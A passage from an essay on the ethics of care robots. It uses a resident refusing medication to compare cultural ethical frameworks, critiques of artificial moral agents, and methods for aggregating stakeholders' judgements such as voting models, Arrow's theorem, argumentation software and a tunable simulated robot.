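| Human rights | Her right to health is a reason to alert someone, and her right to privacy is a reason not to |
| Capabilities | The home makes sure she can get the tablets and understands the risk, then accepts her refusal |

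Poulsen's wheelchair case is easier than the tablet case because a collision can injure other people, while the resident who refuses the tablet mainly endangers herself. Poulsen also ranks wellbeing above pleasure, but the resident may be refusing the tablet for the sake of her wellbeing as she understands it. Rosas accepts that rights conflict, but he thinks people are still "far from arguing in the dark" and can find compromises. He wants the law to constrain the robot in controversial dilemmas. Since laws on privacy and treatment vary between countries, the floor would then depend partly on local values.

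The mixed view is still the most defensible of the four. It can forbid some conduct everywhere, such as restraining a resident, lying to her about who sees her data or ignoring a missed dose of insulin, while allowing local differences in how often a robot reminds people, how formally it addresses them and which relative it contacts first. But its supporters disagree, much as everyone else does, about whether the universal rules should include an adult's right to keep their refusal of a blood-pressure tablet private.

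### Confucian, Buddhist and ubuntu proposals

Some writers have drawn on Confucian, Buddhist and African philosophy to make proposals for robots. Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019) explore a Confucian approach based on roles as an alternative to Western theories based on rules. A robot's duties would then depend on its role, such as nurse, servant or companion.

Elder's *What Confucian Ethics Can Teach Us About Designing Caregiving Robots* contains the most detailed proposal for elder care. It draws on *filial piety*, the duty to care for one's parents. Elder shows that classical texts contradict the idea, common among outsiders, that this duty means obedience. The philosopher Xunzi wrote that good children disobey when obeying would endanger their parents, disgrace them or lead to an uncivilised life. Children also have a duty to *remonstrate*, or tell their parents gently and respectfully when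 the parents are doing wrong.

A further aim is to protect the affection between parent and child. The legendary sage-king Shun married without asking his abusive parents, because he knew they would refuse and he would resent them. Elder applies the same reasoning to a patient who resists taking medicine. It may be better for a robot to give the reminders and keep a log for medical providers, so that the patient does not feel that her family has turned against her.

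In the test case, then, Elder's robot would inform the doctor and spare the son a quarrel with his mother. A designer who assumed that "Confucian" meant "tell the eldest son" would have built a different robot. But the resident asked the robot to tell nobody, so Elder's solution gives up her privacy to protect her relationship with her son.

Elder also approves of a system that a daughter helped develop for her father, who had dementia. If he went near the door of his flat at night, a recording of her voice encouraged him to go back to bed, and if he left anyway, the system alerted staff. A similar recording could remind a parent to take a tablet. Using the parent's trust in the child this way could be comforting or manipulative, depending on whether the parent would have agreed to it.

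*The anthropomorphization of AI and the concept of Buddhist compassion* (Miao, 2026) bases a robot's design on four Buddhist attitudes: loving-kindness, compassion, joy in others' happiness and equanimity. Miao models the robot on Guanyin, a *bodhisattva* (a being who seeks to free others from suffering) whom many Buddhists revere for her compassion. The robot's software would look for signs of distress, confusion or unmet needs, and if it found any, it could change the robot's plans to relieve the suffering or call for help. Buddhism denies that there is a permanent self, so Miao argues that whether the robot has intentions of its own matters less than whether its behaviour reliably reduces suffering.

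Miao thinks this approach is more flexible than fixed rules about honesty. If a terminally ill patient asked to have their condition concealed, the robot could adjust what it communicated to suit the patient's state of mind. But to detect distress from faces, voices and vital signs, the robot has to monitor people almost constantly, a drawback that Miao's emphasis on compassion may obscure.

In *ubuntu*, an ethical outlook from southern Africa, a person becomes fully a person through relationships with other people. Friedman (2022), in *Ethical concerns with replacing human relations with humanoid robots*, uses this idea to examine how relationships with robots may affect people's moral character and development. This raises the question, which the medication dilemma leaves out, of what happens to a family or a care home when a machine takes over persuading, worrying and checking.

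These ideas would lead to different behaviour. Suppose the resident shouts at the robot when it reminds her to take her tablet. Elder suggests a robot might respond only to polite requests, or say "that's not nice!", partly because rudeness damages her relationships and her character. Miao holds that a robot's kindness should not depend on the user's mood, so Miao's robot would keep helping her as before. If she refused the tablet calmly, Elder's robot would log the refusal for the doctor, but Miao's might let it pass unless it detected distress. A robot designed on ubuntu principles might encourage her to talk to someone close to her, though Friedman does not propose a rule for this case.

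None of these writers wants robots just to copy local customs. Elder presents filial piety as useful outside Confucian cultures, and Miao offers Buddhist compassion as a framework for robots around the world. Coeckelbergh, in *The Ubuntu Robot*, argues that robots can help people reflect on their own culture and change how they do things. All three are debating how anyone should treat older people. A firm that installed Elder's rules only in China and Miao's only in Thailand would be applying them more narrowly than either writer proposes.

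### Objections to local fit

A firm that wants to respect a community's values has to find out what they are, and the people it asks may benefit from the answer. If the manager of a care home consults the heads of families, they may describe a custom that gives them the last word. A resident and the daughter-in-law who looks after her might describe it differently. A robot that followed the heads' account would give sons in that role a new way to monitor their mothers.

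One reply is that outsiders have interests too, since a manufacturer's "universal" default may happen to suit the insurers or care-home chains that buy its robots. A more constructive reply is that traditions include their own critics. More than two thousand years ago, Xunzi gave children grounds for disobeying their parents, so someone who questions a family custom is not necessarily bringing in foreign values. Neither reply removes the practical problem, which a firm can reduce only by consulting the less powerful members of a community separately and in private.

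People also adapt their wishes to what they are allowed, forming what philosophers call *adaptive preferences*. The economist Amartya Sen's best-known example is a 1944 survey near Calcutta in which widows reported poor health far less often than widowers, although widows were a particularly deprived group. A woman who has deferred first to her husband and then to her son may sincerely say that her son should decide about her medication. But if she has never had the chance to decide, her answer is weak evidence that she would not want to make the decision herself.

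But designers who dismissed every such answer could override anyone they disagreed with. People's wishes also adapt to their circumstances in individualistic societies. An American widower who insists that his health is nobody else's business may have learned to prefer privacy because his children live far away. It would be arbitrary to treat his wish as authentic and hers as the product of her circumstances. It would be fairer to give both of them a real alternative, explain it without their relatives present, and ask again later. If she still wants her son to decide, the robot should accept her choice.

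Cultural labels encourage stereotypes. Miao claims that Japanese care robots emphasise emotional comfort while American ones, such as a pill dispenser, are practical, and attributes the difference to Buddhism and Western individualism. Ordinary Japanese care homes do not fit this picture well, since far more of them have monitoring devices than communication devices. Elder warns against contrasting a "relational" East with an "individualist" West, and recommends modular designs because no single system will suit every user.

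The usual reply is that a robot that ignores culture is not neutral, because its default comes from the culture of whoever built it. This is true, but it is a reason to learn about many cultures before choosing a default, not to assign values to a resident because of her surname. In the test case, the community's custom is a good reason to ask the resident about her son, but her answer should then decide whether the robot rings him.

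### The case against moral machines

Some critics think this debate starts from a mistake, because robots should not make moral decisions at all. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) reject the usual arguments for building *artificial moral agents*, meaning robots that reason about moral questions without human input at the time. They propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have this ability and want engineers to build "safe robots" instead.

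They distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home needs training to be safe around residents, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, works in life-and-death situations, but it only advises the person who answers the call. If a machine might hurt someone, engineers can add safety features, such as the sensor that stops a lift door from closing on people, or restrict where people use it.

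Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also doubt that anyone knows enough about morality to program it. Every theory of how people come to know moral truths faces serious objections. A machine's consistency is a benefit only if its principles are right, and a robot sold in thirty countries could repeat the same mistake in all of them. They also worry that people who hand moral decisions to machines will lose the skill of making them. Neely replies that people are unlikely to hand over all their moral decisions, just as she does not do all her arithmetic on a calculator.

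Alan Winfield, a roboticist who builds simple ethical robots for experiments, gives another reason for caution. He reports in Poulsen and colleagues' paper that he and a colleague made an ethical robot aggressive by changing less than one line of code. Rosas adds that today's care robots can manage without moral reasoning. Programmers can use ethical principles to write rules for what the robot should do in each situation, and the robot only has to identify the situation.

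But those programmers still have to decide what the rules should be. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe an older person who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. Their example shows how hard it is to say what a good robot would do, but a robot without moral reasoning will also either fetch the wine or not.

The replies in the joint paper differ. The Andersons would have the robot follow the doctor's instructions, which might include contacting her if the patient starts to drink heavily. Poulsen puts wellbeing before pleasure. Neely thinks a robot whose job is to look after someone's health should probably refuse, while one that serves as a second pair of hands should fetch the wine. She notes that for a dying patient in palliative care, the pleasure may matter more than the harm. This disagreement among machine ethicists counts somewhat against the Andersons' hope for consensus in elder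 care.

Building a "safe" robot does not settle the medication dilemma either. If safety means protecting the resident's body, the safest robot reports every missed tablet, which puts her health above her privacy. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins themselves insist that ethics is more than safety. The example of Corti does not help. Passing information to a human who then decides is uncontroversial when someone has rung the emergency services, because the caller wants help. The resident wants to be left alone, so whether the robot should pass on her information at all is the question in dispute.

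Van Wynsberghe's earlier paper with Santoni de Sio, *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, acknowledges that designers have to choose values and proposes a way to decide which ones to embed in each of a robot's functions. It distinguishes activities done for an external result from those done for their own sake, and concludes that robots may take over at least the parts of care that aim at a result. Delivering a pill on time is done for a result, while a nurse's conversation with a patient about why she has stopped taking it has value in itself. Reporting the refusal is harder to classify, because a machine can do it in a second but it can change the relationship between the resident, her son and the staff.

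The critics' strongest point is that people remain responsible for a fixed rule they chose for a robot. They can be asked to justify it, and nobody can blame the machine's judgement. This helps the resident only if she knows what the rule is. Winfield thinks that an older person should be able to ask her robot, "what would you do if I forget to take my medicine?" and get a plain answer. A robot could give one whether it reasoned about ethics or looked up a setting, and if she did not like the answer, she could object before she missed any medicine.

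## Combining many people's judgements into one policy

A care robot needs one policy for what to do when a resident misses a tablet, even if the people around her disagree about it. Residents may be able to change some settings, but the robot still needs a default for those who never choose. Some rules also affect a whole building, such as how many alerts the robot sends to the only nurse on night duty. *Aggregation* is any procedure that turns many people's moral judgements into one policy. Researchers have tried asking people which rules they would accept, holding votes in which statistical models stand in for people, and using software to work through the arguments of everyone with a stake in the outcome.

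### Asking people which rules they accept

The researchers Dieter Vanderelst and Jurgen Willems tested the simplest method on a case very like the medication dilemma. In Robohub's *Survey* (2016), they asked readers what a robot should do when Annie, an older woman living at home, refuses her medicine. They argued that academics, engineers and lawmakers had dominated such discussions, and that developers should ask patients, families and carers instead. They added that users might have to tune their robots substantially if opinions varied widely.

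For the full study, 304 people completed a questionnaire on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Vanderelst and Willems kept the answers of 223 people in the United States and excluded the rest for reasons such as failing a check question. Participants saw 12 responses to Annie's refusal, six of which might intrude on her privacy and six on her autonomy. The mildest were to accept the refusal or repeat the request, and the harshest was to restrain her physically. Participants ranked each set of six by how intrusive the responses were. They then marked which of the 12 were permissible for each of eight illnesses that Annie would develop without the medicine, from trivial complaints to acute schizophrenia and severe Parkinson's disease.

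On a scale where 1 means that everyone gives the same ranking and 0 means no agreement, respondents scored 0.37 for the privacy responses and 0.64 for the autonomy responses. They agreed more about particular cases. For about half of the combinations of response and illness, more than 75% gave the same answer about whether the response was permissible. Vanderelst and Willems drew five rules from the areas of agreement:

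- The robot always repeats its request.
- It never restrains the patient.
- If the patient would develop acute schizophrenia without the medicine, it always takes some action.
- If the illness is severe, it records the refusal and informs the doctor, a trusted person or both.
- If the illness is less severe, it never restricts the patient's autonomy.

Anyone can read these rules and object to them, and an engineer can program them directly. But respondents judged what the robot *may* do, while the rules about repeating the request and informing others cover what it *must* do. Someone who thinks a second request is permissible may still think the robot could reasonably let the matter drop. Agreement on each rule also does not guarantee agreement on the whole set. If a different quarter of respondents objected to each of four rules, every respondent would object to one.

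The rules also help least where the medication dilemma is hardest. Respondents disagreed about whether the robot could intrude slightly on Annie's privacy over a less severe illness, which is roughly the question of whether to report a missed blood-pressure tablet. The questionnaire also stated that Annie *would* fall ill, whereas missing a tablet only raises the risk of illness.

Vanderelst and Willems suspect that respondents imagined different robots, and expect more agreement about a real robot in a particular setting. A care home could test this by repeating the survey with its own residents and staff. The original respondents had a median age of 34, and few worked in health care, so they were mostly judging what should happen to someone else.

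### Letting models of people vote

A survey covers only the cases in the questionnaire. To extend people's judgements to new cases, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a model of each person and used the models to decide. Their method has four steps:

1. Each person compares pairs of options and picks the better one. A list of numbers describes the features of each option.
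2. For each person, software estimates how much weight each feature must have to explain that person's choices.
3. The software averages everyone's weights.
4. When a dilemma arises, it scores the available options with the average weights and picks the highest.

In symbols, person *i* has a list of weights β*ᵢ*, and an option *x* has a list of features. The person's score for the option, β*ᵢ* · *x*, is each feature multiplied by its weight, all added up. People do not always choose consistently, so the model gives only a probability that person *i* prefers *x* to *z*:

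P(*x* over *z*) = Φ(β*ᵢ* · *x* − β*ᵢ* · *z*)

Φ converts the lead in score into a probability using the bell curve. A lead of 0 gives 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 84%. With *N* people, the average weights are

β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β*ₙ*) / *N*

and the machine picks the option with the highest β̄ · *x*.

In an invented example with two residents and a nurse, reporting a missed dose scores 1 for health and 0 for privacy, and recording it scores 0 for health and 1 for privacy.

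| Person | Weight on health | Weight on privacy | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First resident | 1 | 2 | Record |
| Second resident | 1 | 2 | Record |
| Nurse | 6 | 1 | Report |
| Average | 2.67 | 1.67 | Report |

The robot reports the dose, although two of the three people would rather it did not. This could be fair if the nurse's weight is larger because much more is at stake for her patients. But a person's weights also depend on how consistently they choose. A resident who cares as much as the nurse but hesitates over difficult cases would get smaller weights, and so less influence.

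Noothigattu and colleagues fitted weights for 23 features to 18,254,285 choices about self-driving cars, made by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine website. To check how much the averaging in step 3 distorted the result, they compared the winner with that of a slower vote among the individual models. The two winners matched in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten.

These figures show that averaging loses little, but they don't show that the individual models describe people well. Visitors had made only about 14 choices each. In a simulation with just ten features, 30 choices per person led to the correct winner 84.3% of the time, and 100 choices 92.4%. Noothigattu and colleagues mention a later technique that improves the individual models by assuming that people's weights come from a common pattern.

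Once the software has a single set of average weights, the usual voting rules provably all accept the same winner. Under two common rules, removing a losing option leaves the winner unchanged. For example, a robot that had chosen to remind a resident would still do so if its network failed and it could no longer report. These properties are useful, but the method gets them by averaging away people's disagreements before the vote.

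The researchers designed the machine to use the vote only after technical and legal solutions have failed. A separate project on kidney exchange gave public opinion an even smaller role. It surveyed 289 people about eight types of patient and used their answers only to break ties between plans that matched the same number of patients with donors. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) builds on the voting approach and names kidney exchange as a possible use.

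Food distribution is a better model for a care home than driving. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, worked with researchers on a system that decides which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. A care home also has a few dozen people who know the work and are affected by the outcome.

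### When no option wins

Counting votes avoids having to measure how strongly people feel, but it can fail to produce an answer. In this invented example, a care home has equal numbers of residents, relatives and nurses, and the members of each group agree on how to rank the robot's three options.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | Record | Remind | Report |
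| Relatives | Report | Record | Remind |
| Nurses | Remind | Report | Record |

Residents and relatives prefer recording to reminding, so recording wins by two groups to one. Residents and nurses prefer reminding to reporting, and relatives and nurses prefer reporting to recording. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each group's ranking is coherent. Whatever the robot does, two-thirds of the people would have preferred a particular alternative. This is the *Condorcet paradox*, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who discovered it.

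If the manager puts two options to the vote and then matches the winner against the third, the result depends on the order of the votes. Starting with record against remind leads to reporting, starting with remind against report leads to recording, and starting with report against record leads to reminding. A manager who knows the rankings can therefore get any result she likes from an apparently fair vote. The *Borda count*, which gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, doesn't help because each option gets three points.

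The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that a cleverer voting rule cannot solve the problem in general. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* explains, except in the very simplest cases no procedure for combining rankings into a collective ranking meets all of these conditions:

- It works for any coherent rankings that people may have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
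- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Designers can still combine judgements under Arrow's theorem, but they have to decide which of its conditions to relax. Letting the manager decide relaxes the condition that no single person dictates the outcome. The Borda count relaxes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so adding an option that nobody chooses can change which of the others wins. Averaging people's weights avoids the theorem by using strength of preference, but designers then face the earlier problem of comparing the strength of a hesitant resident's preferences with a confident nurse's.

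Relaxing the first condition may be realistic for a care robot. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting gives a coherent result when rankings are *single-peaked*, meaning that the options can be placed along one line so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the rankings in Condorcet's paradox are not single-peaked, however the options are ordered along the line.

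The care home's options have a natural order from least to most intrusive: record, remind, report. The residents' and nurses' rankings fit this order, but the relatives rank the middle option last. If the relatives put reminding second instead, it would beat both other options. The home could ask them what they dislike about reminders. They may fear that repeated prompts would upset their mothers, in which case a gentler reminder might resolve the deadlock.

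### Settling it by argument

Votes show what people prefer, but not why. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) rejects majority rule and proposes software that works with stakeholders' reasons. Each stakeholder supplies a set of norms in advance, and the software combines them using *formal argumentation*, a branch of logic for working out which arguments can be accepted together.

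The norms are either definitions, which state what counts as what, obligations, which state what the robot ought to do, or permissions, which state exceptions. A permission defeats an obligation that conflicts with it, while two conflicting obligations defeat each other. An argument is acceptable if no argument defeats it, or if other acceptable arguments defeat every argument that does.

Liao and colleagues illustrate the method with a smart speaker, but it also fits the medication dilemma. Suppose a resident has missed three blood-pressure tablets and asked the robot to tell nobody. A doctor has assessed her and found that she understands the risk. The norms in this example, including the law, are invented.

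| Stakeholder | Norm | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | If I ask for silence, the robot ought to keep my refusal private | Obligation |
| Care home | If a resident misses three doses, the robot ought to tell the nurse | Obligation |
| Doctor | A resident who passes my assessment counts as able to decide for herself | Definition |
| Law | If a resident can decide for herself, the robot may leave the nurse uninformed | Permission |

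The software looks for an answer at up to four levels:

1. It considers each stakeholder's norms separately. The resident's norm requires silence and the care home's requires a report, so there is a conflict.
2. It puts everyone's arguments together. The two obligations defeat each other, which leaves one acceptable set of arguments for silence and another for reporting.
3. It pools the norms so that one stakeholder's norm can build on another's. The doctor's definition and the law's permission now form a new argument: the resident passed the assessment, so she can decide for herself, so the robot may leave the nurse uninformed. This defeats the care home's obligation, and the robot keeps the refusal private.
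4. If a conflict remains, the software applies rules about which stakeholder takes priority in which circumstances.

In this case the third level settles the matter using something that neither the doctor nor the law could contribute alone. The robot can also explain its decision by naming the norm that defeated the care home's norm. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which discusses the design in connection with software that learns from rewards, also describes this as an advantage.

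But pooling norms can create more conflicts. In the smart speaker example, it increases the number of conflicting pairs of obligations from two to five, and only the fourth level resolves them. At that level, the rules put the law above both the user and the manufacturer, and the speaker reports a threat instead of protecting its user's privacy.

If the law in the care example contained no permission, the robot would also need the fourth level. A sensible rule might put the care home first when a missed dose threatens the resident's life and the resident first otherwise. The robot would then report missed insulin but not a few missed blood-pressure tablets. Somebody has to write that rule, though, and Liao and colleagues take such rules as given. The care home could also influence the result by how it defines a threat to life, for example by counting three missed tablets as one. If the doctor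 defines it differently, the conflict may remain after all four levels. The software could then leave the choice to the robot, which would probably use the manufacturer's default.

An earlier version, presented in *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018), depended even more on an ordering that someone had to supply. In its example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana and has to decide whether to call the police. The example ranks legality first and health last. The house calls the police under one method of comparing sets of values, but calling and not calling are tied under another. The paper leaves open who should set the ordering and how to treat stakeholders fairly. For example, someone who submits norms after seeing everyone else's could tailor them to win. The paper suggests that social choice theory, the study of voting and other collective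 decisions, could help with fairness. Choosing the priority rules may therefore require a vote, which the method was meant to avoid.

The method also ignores how many people supply a norm, so one supplied by a hundred residents has no more force than one supplied by a single resident. This protects a lone dissenter, but it also lets one unusual norm from a manufacturer block something that everyone in a care home wants.

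Liao and colleagues argue in a short summary of their work that people can't simply settle the difficult situations before the robot goes into use, even if they know them beforehand, because a machine's stakeholders change during its lifetime. They certainly change in a care home, where residents arrive and die and relatives fall out. With Jiminy, staff can add or remove one stakeholder's norms without starting again, and see who supported each decision.

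### Counting people, countries or roles

Whichever method a firm uses, it has to decide how much weight to give each answer. Suppose 1,000 people in two countries choose what the robot should do about a missed blood-pressure tablet, and everyone with the same role in the same country gives the same answer. All the figures are invented.

| Role | Large country | Small country |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 600 choose record | 60 choose report |
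| Relatives | 200 choose remind | 30 choose report |
| Nurses | 100 choose remind | 10 choose remind |

The firm can count every person equally, average the two countries' percentages, or average the three roles' percentages.

| What counts equally | Record | Remind | Report | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person | 60% | 31% | 9% | Record |
| Each country | 33% | 22% | 45% | Report |
| Each role | 30% | 62% | 7% | Remind |

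The same answers can therefore justify any of the three policies. Counting countries equally gives someone in the small country nine times the influence of someone in the large one, and counting roles equally gives a nurse six times the influence of a resident.

Counting each person equally lets recruitment affect the result. Residents outnumber nurses six to one in this survey, perhaps only because the nurses were too busy to answer. Averaging the Moral Machine's visitors has a similar effect, because countries with more visitors count for more, whatever their populations. Counting countries equally makes sense for an international standard that every government has to accept, but not for choosing a robot's behaviour in one town.

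Giving every role equal weight prevents the largest group from outvoting the others, but it assumes that each role deserves an equal say on every question. In the 412 Food Rescue project, participants decided how much weight each group should have, and they gave the charity's own staff the most because the staff knew the whole operation. Residents of a care home might give its staff less weight.

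It would be better to weight each group's judgements separately for each question, because a single set of weights would give each group too much influence over some questions and too little over others. Residents have the strongest claim to decide whether a refusal stays private, since it concerns their bodies and their lives. Nurses know how many alerts they can answer in a night, and relatives can say when they are willing to take a call.

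Some people would also give weight to the views of whoever pays for the robot. Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (2015) points out that the buyer may be the patient, a hospital or a worried relative. A daughter who buys a robot may be entitled to return it, but it is hard to see why buying it should give her more say over her mother's tablets than a daughter who could not afford one.

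### Whom to ask, and when

*Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025) notes that decision-makers do not know whose interests to take into account, or how. It also raises the question of who should decide for people with cognitive impairments, which no voting rule answers. A survey that excludes residents with dementia omits the people a reminder robot is most likely to serve, but letting relatives answer for them gives the relatives two votes. A care home could instead survey people in the early stages of dementia and count those answers as their votes later.

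A policy could also draw on experts' judgements. Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, surveyed ordinary adults and ethics experts about a robot that sorts pills with an older adult. The ordinary adults gave their own ethical choices, while the experts applied formal theories such as utilitarianism and care ethics. The ordinary adults, and the experts applying most of the theories, were wary of deception when the older adult performed badly at this high-risk task. This agreement is reassuring, but opinions may differ more about reporting a refusal.

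People's first reactions may also differ from their *considered judgements*, the views they hold after learning the facts and hearing objections. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that the website's visitors may have been poorly informed or hasty, but believe that much of this noise cancels out in the average. Random mistakes do cancel out, but shared ones don't. If most respondents are healthy and underestimate how tiring a fifth reminder is, asking more people like them will not correct the average.

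A care home could give residents, relatives and nurses the same information about missed doses and side effects, let them discuss it, and have them vote after a month with the robot. This might reduce the risk of a majority cycle, since List and colleagues found in 2013 that people's rankings tended to become closer to single-peaked after organised discussions of public issues. Discussion probably helped participants agree on what the question was about, even when they still disagreed about the answer.

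Considered judgements should generally replace first reactions, but discussion has its own biases. Confident speakers can dominate, and a resident who depends on a nurse for her bath may not want to contradict her. Separate meetings and a secret ballot would help. Keeping a record of people's first answers would also help, because a large shift among the residents towards the nurses' view could come from pressure as well as from learning.

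### The tyranny of the majority

Even a careful vote can leave a minority losing repeatedly. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined this danger in the averaging method of Noothigattu and colleagues. They assumed two groups, with members of each group sharing the same preferences, and looked at how often the minority got its way when the groups disagreed. Even if everyone answers honestly, the minority wins a smaller share of these disagreements than its share of the population, and it wins even less often as the groups' values diverge.

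For example, suppose the minority is 30% of the population, the two groups' weights are equally large overall, and the cases are spread evenly. The minority then wins about 26% of the disputed cases if the groups' values are unrelated (their lists of weights are at right angles), and about 13% if their values are nearly opposed (an angle of 150 degrees).

People may also answer strategically. A relative who knows that the software will average everyone's weights can pull the average towards health by pretending to care nothing about privacy. Feffer and colleagues found that a stable outcome, in which neither group could gain by changing its answers, does not always exist, and that when it does, the majority wins every disputed case. Other voting methods can also be manipulated. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if a rule with no element of chance chooses among three or more options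 from people's rankings, either one person dictates the result or someone can sometimes gain by voting insincerely.

Noothigattu and colleagues apply legal constraints before voting, so no majority could vote for a robot to do something illegal, such as unlawfully restraining a resident. This protects minorities from serious abuse, but they can still lose many smaller disputes. A lottery would be fairer in one respect, because if the robot followed a randomly chosen person's preference in each case, a 30% minority would win about 30% of disputes. But a resident could never know whether the robot would keep her next missed tablet private, and most people would surely prefer a predictable rule.

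Another reply is that without a vote a smaller group decides, often a few designers. That is a good reason to consult people, but a weak reason to put every question to a vote. Most residents may want their missed tablets reported, but the robot can do that for them and still keep one woman's refusal private. The charge of tyranny is strongest when a majority imposes one rule on everyone even though each person could have their own. It is much weaker for the limit on night-time alerts, because all the residents have to share one limit.

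### Public input into AI guidelines

Since 2024, researchers have applied these ideas to language models, which some care robots use for conversation. Developers already combine people's ratings of a model's answers, often without choosing a rule for doing so, and Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that social choice theory should guide how they do it. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed the same year that when raters differ in ways the data do not record, the standard training method in effect applies a voting rule called the Borda count, which the firm may never have discussed. Siththaranjan's team proposed estimating the range of scores that people might give an answer, instead of a single score, so that developers can see where people disagree.

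Other projects ask the public to write the guidelines. In Collective Constitutional AI, a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a language model and voted on each other's proposals. This approach improves on the survey about Annie, in which respondents could judge only the researchers' 12 options. A resident could propose that the robot ask why she is refusing the tablet, an option the robot did not have in the medication dilemma.

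The project also counted votes in a way that protects minorities. The software sorted participants into groups with similar voting patterns and favoured proposals that did well in every group. One way to do this is to multiply the groups' approval rates instead of averaging over everyone. Suppose one group contains 80% of the people and another 20%, and they vote on two invented proposals:

| Proposal | Large group | Small group | Average over everyone | Product |
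|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the family about every missed dose | 90% | 30% | 78% | 0.27 |
| Tell residents on the first day who will hear about missed doses | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

Using the average leads to telling the family, while using the product leads to the proposal that both groups can accept. However, proposals acceptable to everyone are often general, and the software sets aside those that divide people. Both groups might accept "respect the resident's choices", but that doesn't settle whether a robot should report her third missed tablet.

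In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge answers from its models, and compared their views with the guidelines it had already published. It changed some of the guidelines as a result, which gave the public some influence, but the firm still decided which disagreements to act on. A care home could go further by promising in advance to adopt any lawful rule that residents, relatives and nurses each approve, and to explain in writing why it rejected any other proposal.

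## Adjusting a robot to a place or a person

A rule that residents, relatives and nurses have all approved can still be wrong for one of them. The home could avoid some of these mistakes if its staff or the resident could adjust the robot's values. Writing a new rule book for each place would take a lot of work. Ramanayake and Nallur cite an estimate that a self-driving car would need nearly 200 rules, ordered in several ways, and a national public consultation to settle them. They propose keeping a few rules and letting people tune the robot's "character", which consists of three numbers.

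### Inside a tunable medication robot

Their robot exists only in a computer simulation of an assisted-living home. Whenever it has to choose, its software examines each possible action in four steps:

1. It checks the action against two rules. The robot must obey the resident's instructions, and it must report to the care worker if she acknowledges a reminder but does not take the medicine.
2. It scores the action for autonomy and for wellbeing.
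3. It looks up the three most similar cases in a store that an expert has judged, giving the closest ones the most weight. These indicate whether the expert would accept the action and which value the expert had in mind.
4. If the rules and the expert disagree, it compares the scores with the robot's character settings. There is one setting for autonomy, one for wellbeing and one for willingness to take risks, each on a scale up to 10.

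The autonomy scores described with the medication dilemma are the same for every resident. The wellbeing score depends on the medicine and on how many doses in a row the resident has missed.

If an action breaks no rule and the expert approves of it, the robot accepts it. If the action breaks a rule and the expert disapproves, the robot rejects it. The character settings don't affect either decision.

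They do matter if, for example, the expert thinks reporting a missed painkiller would intrude too much on the resident's autonomy. Reporting breaks no rule, so the robot rejects it only if reporting's autonomy score is below (*C* − 10)/10, where *C* is the autonomy setting. A robot set at 8 has a threshold of −0.2 and rejects reporting, which scores −0.7. A robot set at 2 has a threshold of −0.8 and allows it, as long as the risk is acceptable.

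Recording the missed dose breaks the rule about reporting, so it has to pass a harder test. The expert must approve of it, and it must score at least (10 − *C*)/10 on the value the expert had in mind. If that value is autonomy, recording scores 0.5, which is enough only when *C* is 5 or more. The table assumes both actions pass the checks on wellbeing and risk.

| Autonomy setting | Reporting needs at least | Reporting (−0.7) | Recording needs at least | Recording (0.5) |
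|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.8 | Allowed | 0.8 | Rejected |
| 4 | −0.6 | Rejected | 0.6 | Rejected |
| 8 | −0.2 | Rejected | 0.2 | Allowed |

At any setting between 3 and 5, the robot rejects both reporting and recording. A manager who chooses 4 as a compromise between the two would leave the robot able only to remind the resident again, if it doesn't reject that too.

The risk setting limits how much possible harm the robot will accept when it departs from the rules or the expert's opinion. The limit rises slowly from 0 at a setting of 0 to 0.23 at 5, then steeply to 1.0 at 10. A robot with a low risk setting can therefore refuse to record a missed dose even if its autonomy setting is high.

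### Four characters and six cases

Ramanayake and Nallur gave the robot four characters and tested each with three medicines, both when the simulated resident had missed no doses and when she had missed two. She always snoozed and acknowledged the reminders without taking the medicine. In the table, "at once" means as soon as she acknowledged a reminder without taking the dose.

| Case | High autonomy, very low risk | High autonomy, high risk | Moderate on all three | High wellbeing, high risk |
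|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller, none missed before | Keeps reminding | Records after more reminders | Records after more reminders | Reports after a second broken acknowledgement |
| Painkiller, two missed before | Keeps reminding | Records after one more reminder | Keeps reminding | Reports at once |
| Blood-pressure medicine, none missed before | Reports after more reminders | Reports after more reminders | Reports after more reminders | Reports at once |
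| Blood-pressure medicine, two missed before | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once |
| Insulin, none or two missed before | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once |

Character made a difference in only three of the six cases. In the others, the expert agreed with the rule that the robot should report at once, so the settings had no effect. This is a sensible safeguard when the medicine is insulin. But a single practitioner supplied all the expert opinions, and so also decided when a resident's values would count.

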